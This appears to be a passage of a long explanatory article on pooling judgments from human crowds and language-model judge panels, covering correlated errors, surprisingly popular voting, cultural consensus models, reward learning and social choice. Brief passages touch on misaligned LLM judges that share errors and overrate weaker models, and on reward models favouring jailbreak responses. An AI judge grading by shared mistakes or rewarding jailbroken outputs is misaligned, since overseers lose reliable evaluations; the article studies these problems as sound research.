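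The effective sample size doesn't determine how often the majority is right, though. With ten cookbooks, the majority is right 73% of the time if a coin settles ties. Suppose the members of another crowd answer separately, but one question in ten is a trick question. They are right 65% of the time on ordinary questions and 16% of the time on trick ones. Their average accuracy and the correlation between their errors are almost the same as with the cookbooks, so the effective sample size is also about ten. Yet the majority is right about 90% of the time, even if more judges are added, because it gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick ones wrong.

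In this crowd, a large majority can be evidence that the majority is wrong. A split of 84 to 16 is typical of a trick question and very unusual for an ordinary one. A cook who knew the crowd's accuracy on each kind of question should put the odds that the minority is right at about 900 to 1.

### Why agreement can't expose a mistake that everyone shares

Some kinds of dependence show up in the answers. In the one-accuracy model, any four judges with independent errors satisfy

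$$(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{CD}-1)=(2a_{AC}-1)(2a_{BD}-1)$$

where $a_{AB}$ is how often A and B agree. Both sides equal the product of the four judges' values of $2p-1$. If A and B share a cookbook, they agree too often and the left side is too large.

A mistake that the whole crowd shares leaves no such trace, for the following reasons:

1. The cook sees only the judges' answers.
2. The judges report what people commonly believe about tiramisu, and their chance of a slip is the same whether or not the belief is true.
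3. The answers are therefore equally probable whether the common belief is true or false.
4. Bayes' rule changes the odds only if the answers are more probable in one case than in the other.

The judges' answers can therefore show what the common belief is, but they can't change the probability that it is true. If 90% of common beliefs about ingredients are true, a cook with no other information can be at most 90% sure about eggs, however many judges agree.

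Assuming that the crowd is usually right rules out the mirror solution to Dawid and Skene's model, but it doesn't help here, because a crowd that is usually right can still be wrong about eggs. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every evaluation of a set of judges that is logically consistent with their answers, including those in which the judges' errors are correlated.

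Correcting a shared error requires information besides the answers, or judges who don't hold the same belief. Gold questions let the cook measure how often the common belief is wrong. If the crowd gets five of 50 gold questions wrong, it will probably get about a tenth of the others wrong too, provided the gold questions are no easier than the rest. Gold questions don't show which of the other answers are wrong, but prior knowledge can. For example, a cook who has seen mascarpone cream set firmly without gelatine has a reason to doubt the crowd's answers about gelatine.

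Features of the question can also help if the cook knows that something irrelevant, such as the screen layout, pushes people towards one answer. Judges from different backgrounds may also have learned about tiramisu from different sources. If the cook checks that they did, agreement between a pastry chef in Treviso and a home baker in Ohio should count for more than agreement between two readers of the same blog.

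### Modelling the causes of shared errors

Wauthier and Jordan (2011), in *Bayesian Bias Mitigation for Crowdsourcing*, describe each judge as a combination of habits that other judges may share. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether a triangle was to the left of a rectangle or above it. When the triangle was both, some workers might compare the centres of the shapes while others compared their edges. Each habit $b$ is a list of weights $\gamma_b$ on the measurements $x$ of the picture, and judge $l$ gives one of the two answers with probability

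$$\Phi\Big(x^\top\sum_b z_{lb}\,\gamma_b\Big)$$

where $z_{lb}$ is 1 if the judge has that habit and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi$ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The model learns the habits, who has them and how many there are.

The researcher enters the model as one more judge, who in this experiment always compared centres and labelled about 60 pictures. These gold labels show which habits the researcher has, and so which workers' answers help to predict the researcher's. Wauthier and Jordan used 523 pictures on which the three workers who saw each one had disagreed, and tested the methods on similar pictures:

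| Method | Error with about 60 gold labels | Error with 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the majority answers | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Classifier trained on the gold labels alone | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Shared-habits model, extra labels chosen at random | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Shared-habits model, extra labels chosen by the model | 3.1% | 1.9% |

With few gold labels, adding the workers' answers cut the error rate by almost half. With 100 more gold labels, chosen at random, the gold labels alone gave the same error rate as the full model, although the full model's probabilities were still much better. The full model was not compared with one that gives each judge a separate reliability, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modelling what judges share.

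Item difficulty is a simpler shared cause. If a photograph looks blurred to everyone, many judges will make errors on it. GLAD, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compared, multiplies a judge's ability by a number that approaches zero as the item gets harder. On their datasets, it scored only about a tenth of a point higher than ZenCrowd, which models only the judges. Difficulty in GLAD can reduce a competent judge to guessing but can't make that judge do worse than chance, so the model can't represent trick questions.

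Other models allow for shared errors without specifying a cause. Liao and colleagues mention EBCC, which extends Kim and Ghahramani's Bayesian classifier combination to correlated workers. A table of every way that $n$ judges could answer a yes/no question has $2^n$ entries, too many for a large crowd. EBCC approximates this table by combining simpler ones in which the judges are independent. In effect, each true answer has several hidden subtypes, such as ordinary and trick questions, and judges err independently within each subtype.

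Correcting for dependence between judges has had mixed results. Kohli cites a 2025 method called CARE, which models what language-model judges have in common and reduced errors in their pooled answers by up to 25%. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, such corrections beat majority vote on a general exam but not on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. We would expect that failure from the argument about shared beliefs.

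Factor-BT deals with causes that the researcher can name. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, designed it for comparisons in which people tend to pick whatever is on the left of the screen. Judge $s$ follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability $\sigma(\gamma_s)$ and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features $x$ of the task:

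$$P(A\text{ beats }B\mid s)=\sigma(\gamma_s)\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\big(1-\sigma(\gamma_s)\big)\,\sigma(b_s\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $b_s$ is the strength of the judge's preference for the left. Suppose a judge pays attention half the time and otherwise picks the left-hand option 88% of the time, and tiramisu is either better than cheesecake by 1 or worse by 1. If the judge picks tiramisu, the odds that it is better rise by a factor of 1.4 when it is on the left and 2.2 when it is on the right. The factor is larger on the right because the judge chose tiramisu despite the bias.

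In one of Bugakova and colleagues' tests, workers on a platform owned by Yandex compared Google's first page of search results with Yandex's fifth. Some workers could recognise Yandex's design and tended to favour it. As the researchers added spammers who always chose the left-hand option, only Factor-BT and plain Bradley-Terry kept ranking Google higher. In another test, they added some spammers who favoured the left and others who favoured Yandex. Factor-BT and Crowd-BT both got the order right, but Crowd-BT, which doesn't model these biases, looked more stable.

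Shejole and colleagues later measured Factor-BT's accuracy on their two real datasets. It scored 79.16% on faces, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry, and 69.47% on passages, compared with 68.04%. Crowd-BT did slightly better on both. Randomising which option appears on the left is a simpler remedy for position bias, because the bias then favours each option equally often.

### Asking judges to predict the crowd

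Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people think it is Philadelphia, so a majority vote can give the wrong answer however many people take part. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. As *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains, their rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, which is the one whose actual share of the vote is larger than its average predicted share.

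To see why this can work, suppose that 98% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 80% would say "yes" if it weren't. Suppose also that people know these figures, and that before recalling anything specific they give Philadelphia an 80% chance. Someone who leans towards "yes" becomes 83% sure that Philadelphia is the capital and predicts that 95% of people will say "yes". Someone who has heard that the capital is Harrisburg predicts 85%, because they expect many others not to know. The average prediction is 93%, but only 80% say "yes". "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, since it gets 20% of the vote and the average prediction was 7%.

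The general argument for two answers is short. Let $f_1$ be the share of "yes" answers if "yes" is true and $f_0$ the share if it is false, with $f_1>f_0$. A person who gives "yes" a probability $q$ predicts a share of

$$q f_1+(1-q)f_0$$

which lies between $f_0$ and $f_1$. The average of such predictions lies between them too. The actual share in a large crowd is $f_1$ if "yes" is true, which is above the average prediction, and $f_0$ if it is false, which is below it. A cook who already knew $f_1$ and $f_0$ could apply Bayes' rule to the votes directly. The predictions make up for not knowing this response model.

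The argument assumes that people answer honestly, which *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) identifies as a condition of the original rule. It also assumes that they have a good idea of how common each answer would be in either case. If 98% of people correctly say that Paris is the capital of France, but on average they predict that 99% will, the rule picks "no". The argument also requires some people to know better than the majority. If everyone believes the same false blog post and expects others to believe it, the predictions add no information.

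With more than two possible answers, the rule can fail even when people reason perfectly. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs cases where a false answer is the most surprisingly popular one. The rule is also impractical for full rankings, because ten desserts have 3.6 million possible orders and nobody can predict the share of votes each would get. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings* therefore adapts the rule to votes and predictions that cover only part of the ranking.

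### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use panels of language models in place of human judges, partly in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. People would probably exceed 33% too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

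Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. These shared errors distort scores when one model grades another. A judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

Kohli measured how shared errors affect a panel of nine models from seven model families. The models judged how two statements are related, for example whether one follows from the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the truth.

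| Dataset | Correlation between models' errors | Nine models are worth | Ten people are worth | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. Differences in how hard people found the items explained only 7% of the shortfall. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Dawid and Skene's method did a little worse than majority vote on MNLI and a little better on AlphaNLI.

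The human figures are rough, because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers instead of tracking individual people. They imply a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors. By this measure, an unlimited human crowd would be equivalent to only 6 to 12 independent judges, and an unlimited panel of similar models to about three. People also disagreed on many of the items, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority opinion. But on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

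Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer models. Their judges chose the better of two chatbot answers in RewardBench, a set of test pairs, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a set about safety. The accuracy, correlation and effective size in this table are for RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation | Worth | Majority on RewardBench | Majority on PKU-SafeRLHF |
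|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models have a smaller effective size than the five small ones, meaning they are equivalent to fewer independent judges, yet their majority is right far more often on RewardBench. The mixed panel has the largest effective size but did best only on PKU-SafeRLHF. A project that chose its panel by effective size alone would therefore sometimes pick a worse one.

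Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the 0.56. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong, three judges with otherwise independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.32, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed their estimate, but they report this check for a panel of less accurate models, where such errors matter much less.

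Judges can still fail together when the measured correlation between their votes is low. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on selected pairs so that a group of judges with a strong position bias all got them wrong. As the share of such pairs rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges, up from 3.4. But the majority vote became less reliable, even on pairs where at least three quarters of the judges agreed.

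They also tried giving less weight to agreement between judges who tend to err together. The two filters they designed helped in some artificial tests, but neither met their criteria for a useful gain in any of 11 further settings that involved checking facts or code. They recommend testing any voting rule on about 100 trusted labels before using it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made correlated errors with another kind of automated judge. Possible causes include reading the marking criteria too literally and giving top marks too rarely, but the data couldn't separate these from other explanations.

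If a project replaces its crowd with models, these results favour using one accurate model, checked against trusted labels, over a large panel of similar ones. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better. A common compromise is to accept the models' label when they all agree and send the other items to people. In Kohli's MNLI test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. People reviewing only the items on which the models disagreed would have missed about 29 of the panel's 280 errors, so some of the trusted labels need to cover items on which every model agrees.

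## Disagreement that is not error

Judges can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a café asks two customers to choose between a coffee dessert and a fruit dessert, and they choose differently. One may have misread the question, or they may like different things. Or one may have no real preference and have picked a dessert only because the café asked.

Asking the same people again helps to tell these cases apart:

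| Why the answers conflict | Likely answer to the same question a week later | What more answers would do |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | The other dessert | Correct the mistake |
| Different wants | The same dessert | Measure the split more precisely |
| No settled view | Either one, perhaps depending on the wording | Little, as there may be nothing to measure |

But people repeat misconceptions as consistently as they repeat preferences, so the café can't tell the two apart unless it knows whether the question has a right answer.

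### How a one-truth model treats a minority

Suppose 100 customers each make 20 comparisons between a coffee dessert and a fruit dessert. Sixty always choose coffee and 40 always choose fruit. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every comparison has one right answer. If it starts from the majority vote, it counts the 60 as right every time and the 40 as wrong every time. With a Beta(2,2) prior, the estimated accuracies are 22/24, or 0.92, for the majority and 2/24, or 0.08, for the minority.

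A customer with an accuracy of 0.08 has a weight of −2.40, so each choice of fruit multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 11. The model gives the same probability that coffee is better as it would if all 100 customers had chosen it. Models that estimate rationality reach much the same result by giving the 40 customers a negative rationality.

The same problem affects questions on which the two groups may agree. Suppose the café adds a lemon tart and a pavlova, and only three customers have compared them. All three are from the 40, and all prefer the pavlova. The model reverses their answers and gives odds of 1,331 to 1 that the lemon tart is better.

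If the 40 had agreed with the majority on half of the comparisons, the model would have rated them as guessers and ignored them.

The café needs knowledge beyond the answers to decide whether 40 customers answer backwards or simply like fruit. One answer key, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.08, fits the answers exactly as well as two opposite keys with an accuracy of 0.92 each.

### Testing for a shared answer key

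Anthropologists use *cultural consensus theory* for questions whose answers can only be judged against what a community believes. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) traces the method to a 1986 paper by Romney and colleagues. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

In the original model for yes/no questions, each person knows the community's answer to a share $D$ of the questions and guesses the rest. This share is the person's *cultural competence*. Someone who knows 80% of the answers gets 90% right, so $D=2p-1$, where $p$ is accuracy. If $a_{ij}$ is how often persons $i$ and $j$ agree, then

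$$2a_{ij}-1=D_iD_j$$

which is the agreement equation from Dawid and Skene's one-accuracy model. The difference is in what "right" means. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that using cultural consensus to find facts means assuming that the consensus answer is correct.

The equation also provides a test of whether everyone shares one key. If they do, a single list of competences explains the whole table of agreements. Statisticians check this with the table's *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the table each successive pattern explains. By a common rule of thumb, a shared key is acceptable if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody's competence is negative.

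The test works well for some divisions and badly for others. Suppose 60 people follow one key and 40 follow another, everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own group's key, and there are enough questions to ignore chance:

| How often the two keys agree | First eigenvalue divided by second | Estimated competence of the 60 | Estimated competence of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
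| On 75% of questions | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| On 50% of questions | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Never | Very large | 0.80 | −0.80 |

Two groups that disagree on a quarter of the questions pass the eigenvalue test, and the minority merely looks a little less competent. Two groups with opposite answer keys also pass easily, and the only sign of their disagreement is the negative competences. *Carefully Considering Culture*, which applies the theory to language models, uses the absolute value of each respondent's score. In a table like this one, that would remove the warning.

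### Models with several truths

If the test fails, the model can give each group its own key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* extends a model of this kind, for answers on a continuous scale. In a *mixture model*, the probability of judge $i$'s answers is

$$P(x_i)=\sum_g\pi_g\prod_jP(x_{ij}\mid z_{gj})$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of people in group $g$ and $z_{gj}$ is that group's answer to question $j$. A few answers can be enough to place a person. If 40% of customers prefer fruit and everyone follows their taste nine times in ten, one choice of fruit raises the probability that a new customer belongs to the fruit group from 40% to 86%. A second raises it to 98%. Crowd-PrefRL, the robot-training method that weights judges by their agreement, can also look for minority viewpoints.

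Real tastes overlap more than this. Two people may both love jazz but disagree about opera, and a model that puts them in separate groups can't use one person's views on jazz to predict the other's. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, avoid groups for this reason. In their model, crowdGPPL, person $j$'s reward for item $a$ is a consensus plus personal adjustments:

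$$f_{aj}=t_a+\sum_c v_{ac}\,w_{jc}$$

Here $t_a$ is the consensus reward for item $a$. Each $c$ is a dimension of taste that the model finds in the data, $v_{ac}$ is the item's position on that dimension, and $w_{jc}$ is how much the dimension matters to person $j$. As in Wauthier and Jordan's model, the normal cumulative distribution function turns the difference in reward between two items into the probability that a person picks one over the other.

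Suppose the consensus rewards are 1 for tiramisu and 0.5 for pavlova, and the only dimension is coffee flavour, with tiramisu at 1 and pavlova at −1:

| Customer | $w$ | Reward of tiramisu | Reward of pavlova | Chance of picking tiramisu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves coffee | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 99% |
| Doesn't mind | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Dislikes coffee | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 7% |

The consensus is a kind of average that possibly nobody holds. If half the customers love coffee and half dislike it, the consensus still ranks tiramisu slightly ahead, as in the middle row, although no customer has that slight preference.

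The model uses *Gaussian processes*, priors that give similar items similar rewards. This lets it predict rewards for items that nobody has compared. The priors also shrink any dimension of taste that the data don't support, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance how many dimensions to use.

### What the personal model gained

Simpson and Gurevych first tested the model on people's preferences among kinds of sushi. They gave it a few comparisons from each person and measured how often it predicted that person's other choices. The first two sets have ten kinds of sushi and the last has 100:

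| Model | 100 people, 5 comparisons each | 100 people, 20 comparisons each | 5,000 people, 10 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking for everyone | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A separate model for each person | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| Personal tastes without a consensus | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| Personal tastes with a consensus | 70% | 85% | 78% |

A single ranking for everyone got about a third of the choices wrong, however many comparisons were used to fit it. Using 20 comparisons from each person removed most of that error, so it came mainly from stable differences in taste. Adding the consensus improved the results by only one or two points, about as much as they varied between repeats. Knowing people's age group, gender and region helped only in the smallest set, if at all.

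The researchers generated these comparisons from a ranking that each person had given, so the data leave out slips and changes of mind. Tastes would look less stable if people had made the comparisons themselves.

The other test used judgements from 1,442 crowd workers about which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing. The models had to predict judgements about arguments on topics and sides that they hadn't seen in training:

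| Model | Accuracy on the crowd's view | Accuracy on individuals' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT rewards, extended to new arguments | 75% | 69% |
| One ranking for everyone | 77% | 71% |
| Personal tastes without a consensus | Not reported | 68% |
| Personal tastes with a consensus | 79% | 72% |

Crowd-BT, which treats disagreement as a sign that a worker is unreliable, did worse than a model that treated all workers alike. Part of the gap may come from the extra step Crowd-BT needs to extend its rewards to new arguments. The consensus helped more here than in the sushi data, probably because many workers had answered few questions. But crowdGPPL's gains over a single ranking were small, and its probabilities were slightly less accurate.

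### Why more groups don't settle whose view should count

Even if a model describes every customer's taste perfectly, the café still has to write one menu. It might follow the majority, maximise average enjoyment or make sure that everyone gets a dessert they like. The data can't determine which of these aims the café should choose.

Even with complete rankings from everyone, reasonable voting rules can disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. With desserts in place of their letters, it looks like this:

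| Customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tiramisu | Cheesecake | Trifle |
| 4 | Tiramisu | Trifle | Cheesecake |
| 9 | Cheesecake | Trifle | Tiramisu |
| 4 | Trifle | Tiramisu | Cheesecake |
| 2 | Trifle | Cheesecake | Tiramisu |

Each of these rules puts a different dessert first:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Trifle wins with 25 points, ahead of cheesecake with 24 and tiramisu with 20.
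- **Instant runoff** eliminates the dessert with the fewest first places, which is trifle. Tiramisu then beats cheesecake by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** compares two desserts at a time. Customers prefer tiramisu to cheesecake by 12 to 11, cheesecake to trifle by 13 to 10, and trifle to tiramisu by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and cheesecake comes first.

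No rule avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn any set of individual rankings into one ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options based only on how people rank those two.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers who train language models on human judgements should draw on *social choice theory*, the study of such rules, when deciding who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. They expect the result to be fairer, more accurate on questions of fact and easier for the public to accept. Some of the rules they discuss would suit the café well. For example, a multi-winner rule picks several options that together reflect what voters want, and a language model could similarly list several answers to a controversial question.

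A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes work that uses conditions like Arrow's to identify where current training methods are certain to fail.

### The voting rule hidden in a single reward

A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, such as who gave each answer. They prove that when there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, if it has unlimited data and people compare all pairs equally often.

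A Bradley-Terry fit makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The higher an option's reward, the more wins the model expects, so the option with more wins must have the higher reward. A reward model trained on the 23 customers' comparisons would therefore rank trifle first, although 13 of the customers prefer cheesecake to trifle.

Borda count does not account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit of utility and 20% prefer information about the grant by 20 units. The grant information is better by 3.2 units on average, but most comparisons favour the other content, so training makes the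 chatbot more likely to produce it. Numerical utility scores would preserve the average only if people used the scale in the same way.

People can also gain by lying. Suppose two of the nine customers who like cheesecake best claim to prefer tiramisu to trifle. Trifle falls to 23 points and tiramisu rises to 22, so cheesecake, their favourite, wins with 24.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. A wide range can show that people disagree or that they judged by different standards. They tested this on chatbot comparisons in which some judges looked for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict, and avoiding answers with uncertain rewards made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

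In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask how closely any single reward can fit such comparisons. An exact fit can be impossible even with three customers. If they rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, each by $\log 2$. These gaps add up to $3\log 2$, but reward gaps around a loop always add up to zero. The best single reward scores all three options equally and so predicts an even split on every pair.

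A reward model first reduces each answer to a list of features, and it must give the same reward to answers with the same features. Dong and colleagues show that its loss, beyond the unavoidable minimum, is the sum of two parts:

- **Embedding loss** comes from features too coarse to distinguish answers that people distinguish.
- **Agreement cost** comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, such as the cycle.

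Richer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to expose more cycles. In the example, the lowest total of embedding loss and agreement cost is about 0.057 per comparison, whether or not the features separate all three options. The total is all embedding loss with coarse features and all agreement cost with full detail.

In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The rise at higher levels must come from limited data, the fitting procedure or restrictions on the rewards, since a reward model can ignore extra features and give the same rewards as before. The agreement cost is more fundamental, because neither more data nor better features can remove a cycle in what people want.

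### What an answer is for

Whether to weight people by reliability depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who judge a language model's answers. They can *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide *evidence* about something, or have the *authority* to decide. Evidence can concern a fact or what a community thinks, and these call for different treatment:

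| Role of the answer | Who should answer | Should reliable judges count for more? |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, where reliability means agreement with the designers |
| Evidence of a fact | People who know about the subject | Yes, where reliability means accuracy |
| Evidence of what a community thinks | Usually a representative sample | Only if they are predicting the community's view, not giving their own |
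| Authority to decide | A random, representative group | No |

The reliability models in earlier sections belong in the second row, since they assume a truth that exists apart from the judges. Gold questions measure the designers' own judgement more directly, because the designers can supply the answers. When voters have the authority to decide, there is no separate truth for them to get wrong, so giving dissenters less weight takes away part of their vote.

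Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers said that InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, was aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. In *jury learning*, a 2022 method, developers must choose whose views should determine a label and in what proportion, which Coyne reads as authority.

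Problems arise when a project mixes incompatible roles. For example, a company might ask workers what their community finds offensive and then remove the workers who disagree with its staff. If it then tells the public that the community decided, it also shifts responsibility to the community for a decision it made itself.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers can choose a chatbot's tone, but medicine doses should be decided by evidence, and whether to take sides in a political controversy should be decided by people with the authority to do so. This leaves open how much designers' choices, evidence and authority should each count when they conflict. Coyne thinks a crowd has that authority only if it is representative and, probably, if the company agrees to be bound by its answers, but few paid crowds meet either condition.

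### Preferences that nobody holds

All of these approaches assume that people have views to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether people do before deciding how to combine their answers. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. He called such responses *non-attitudes*. Other people *construct* a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference reflects something about the person but may change with the question's wording.

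They propose four checks:

| Check | What a stable preference should survive | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Answering the same question on another occasion | Yes |
| Wording | A new phrasing with the same meaning | Yes, mainly on three pairs of prompts |
| Order | Swapping the positions of the options | No |
| Related questions | Comparison with other answers about the same value | Only indirectly |

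For the time check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a set of people's scores for chatbot answers. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in using the scale and one as a real but unsettled view.

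The researchers acknowledge that these classes are their own interpretations. They classed every case involving a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that might affect how someone judges a greeting. The strong link they report between content and class therefore results partly from how they assigned the classes. A person's score for a greeting might also depend on which other answers they had just seen.

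The wording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. When two requests meant the same thing, a person's scores for the two differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The evidence that such instability distorts the pooled result is weaker. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the people in PluriHarms into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. But the study measured consistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that person's scores. Someone who gives 10 to a mild request and 90 to a serious one on the same theme can therefore count as inconsistent even if they judged both carefully.

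They also report that filtering out inconsistent people changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their appendix gives 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 is about 11%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Without results for random halves, it is also unclear how many verdicts would change just from halving the number of voters.

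Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. Their results do show a gap in models that give each judge a single reliability value. A person can have firm views about medical advice and none about greetings, so how stable a judgement is depends on both the person and the question.

### The case for one pooled target

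A model that allows several truths can treat a shared misconception as a point of view. If ten people read the same false blog post about gelatine, a mixture model can give them their own answer key. It is therefore safer to assume a single truth for questions of fact.

Personal models also need enough answers from each person. In the argument experiment, a model of personal tastes without a consensus predicted individuals' choices less well than a single ranking for everyone. Predictions for a new customer have to start from the pooled view.

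However much the café knows about each customer, it needs a single target when it makes one decision for all of them. Customers can inspect and object to a single published ranking more easily than thousands of personal reward functions. Coyne makes the related point that responsibility is clearest when developers treat the judges as extending their own judgement and answer for the result.

The café can use a single target without counting anyone's answers in reverse. It can give each of the 100 customers an equal vote, publish the 60 to 40 split, and fill its three places with two coffee desserts and one fruit dessert.

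## Collecting answers from non-experts in practice

When the café collects answers from its customers, the wording of the questions, the number of answers and the choice of judges all limit what any pooling method can achieve.

### Wording the question

Judges should be able to answer from what they already know, so the 2011 concept model uses literal queries about one ingredient rather than membership queries about a whole recipe.

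Saldias-Fuentes, Protopapas and Pichara (2019), in *A Full Probabilistic Model for Yes/No Type Crowdsourcing in Multi-Class Classification*, similarly split multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions. They asked whether an animal is a reptile, instead of asking whether it is a mammal, bird, amphibian or reptile. A student who can't tell whether an animal is a salamander or a lizard can still say that it isn't a bird.

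Their response model resembles a confusion matrix, but each entry is the chance that the judge says "yes" to a class, given the true class. The rows don't have to add up to one, because a judge might say "yes" to "amphibian" for 80% of salamanders and "yes" to "reptile" for 50% of them.

A yes/no answer also carries less information. With four equally likely classes, a correct multiple-choice answer carries 2 bits and a correct yes/no answer 0.81 bits on average.

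In the experiment, eight astronomers and engineers classified stars by how their brightness varied, and 11 university students classified animals. For 80 objects in each set, the judges answered both the multiple-choice question and one to four yes/no questions. The yes/no answers gave the right class for 91.2% of the stars and the multiple-choice answers for 90.0%, a difference of one star. Both formats gave the right class for every animal.

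With only four classes, multiple choice is a better default than yes/no questions, unless many judges know only some of the classes. In the records of Saldias-Fuentes and colleagues, a multiple-choice question took less than twice as long as a yes/no question. Judges answered about 2.5 yes/no questions per object, so the yes/no format took at least 25% longer. By the researchers' own measure, the yes/no format needs less effort, because they count one multiple-choice question as equal to four yes/no questions.

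### How many answers to buy

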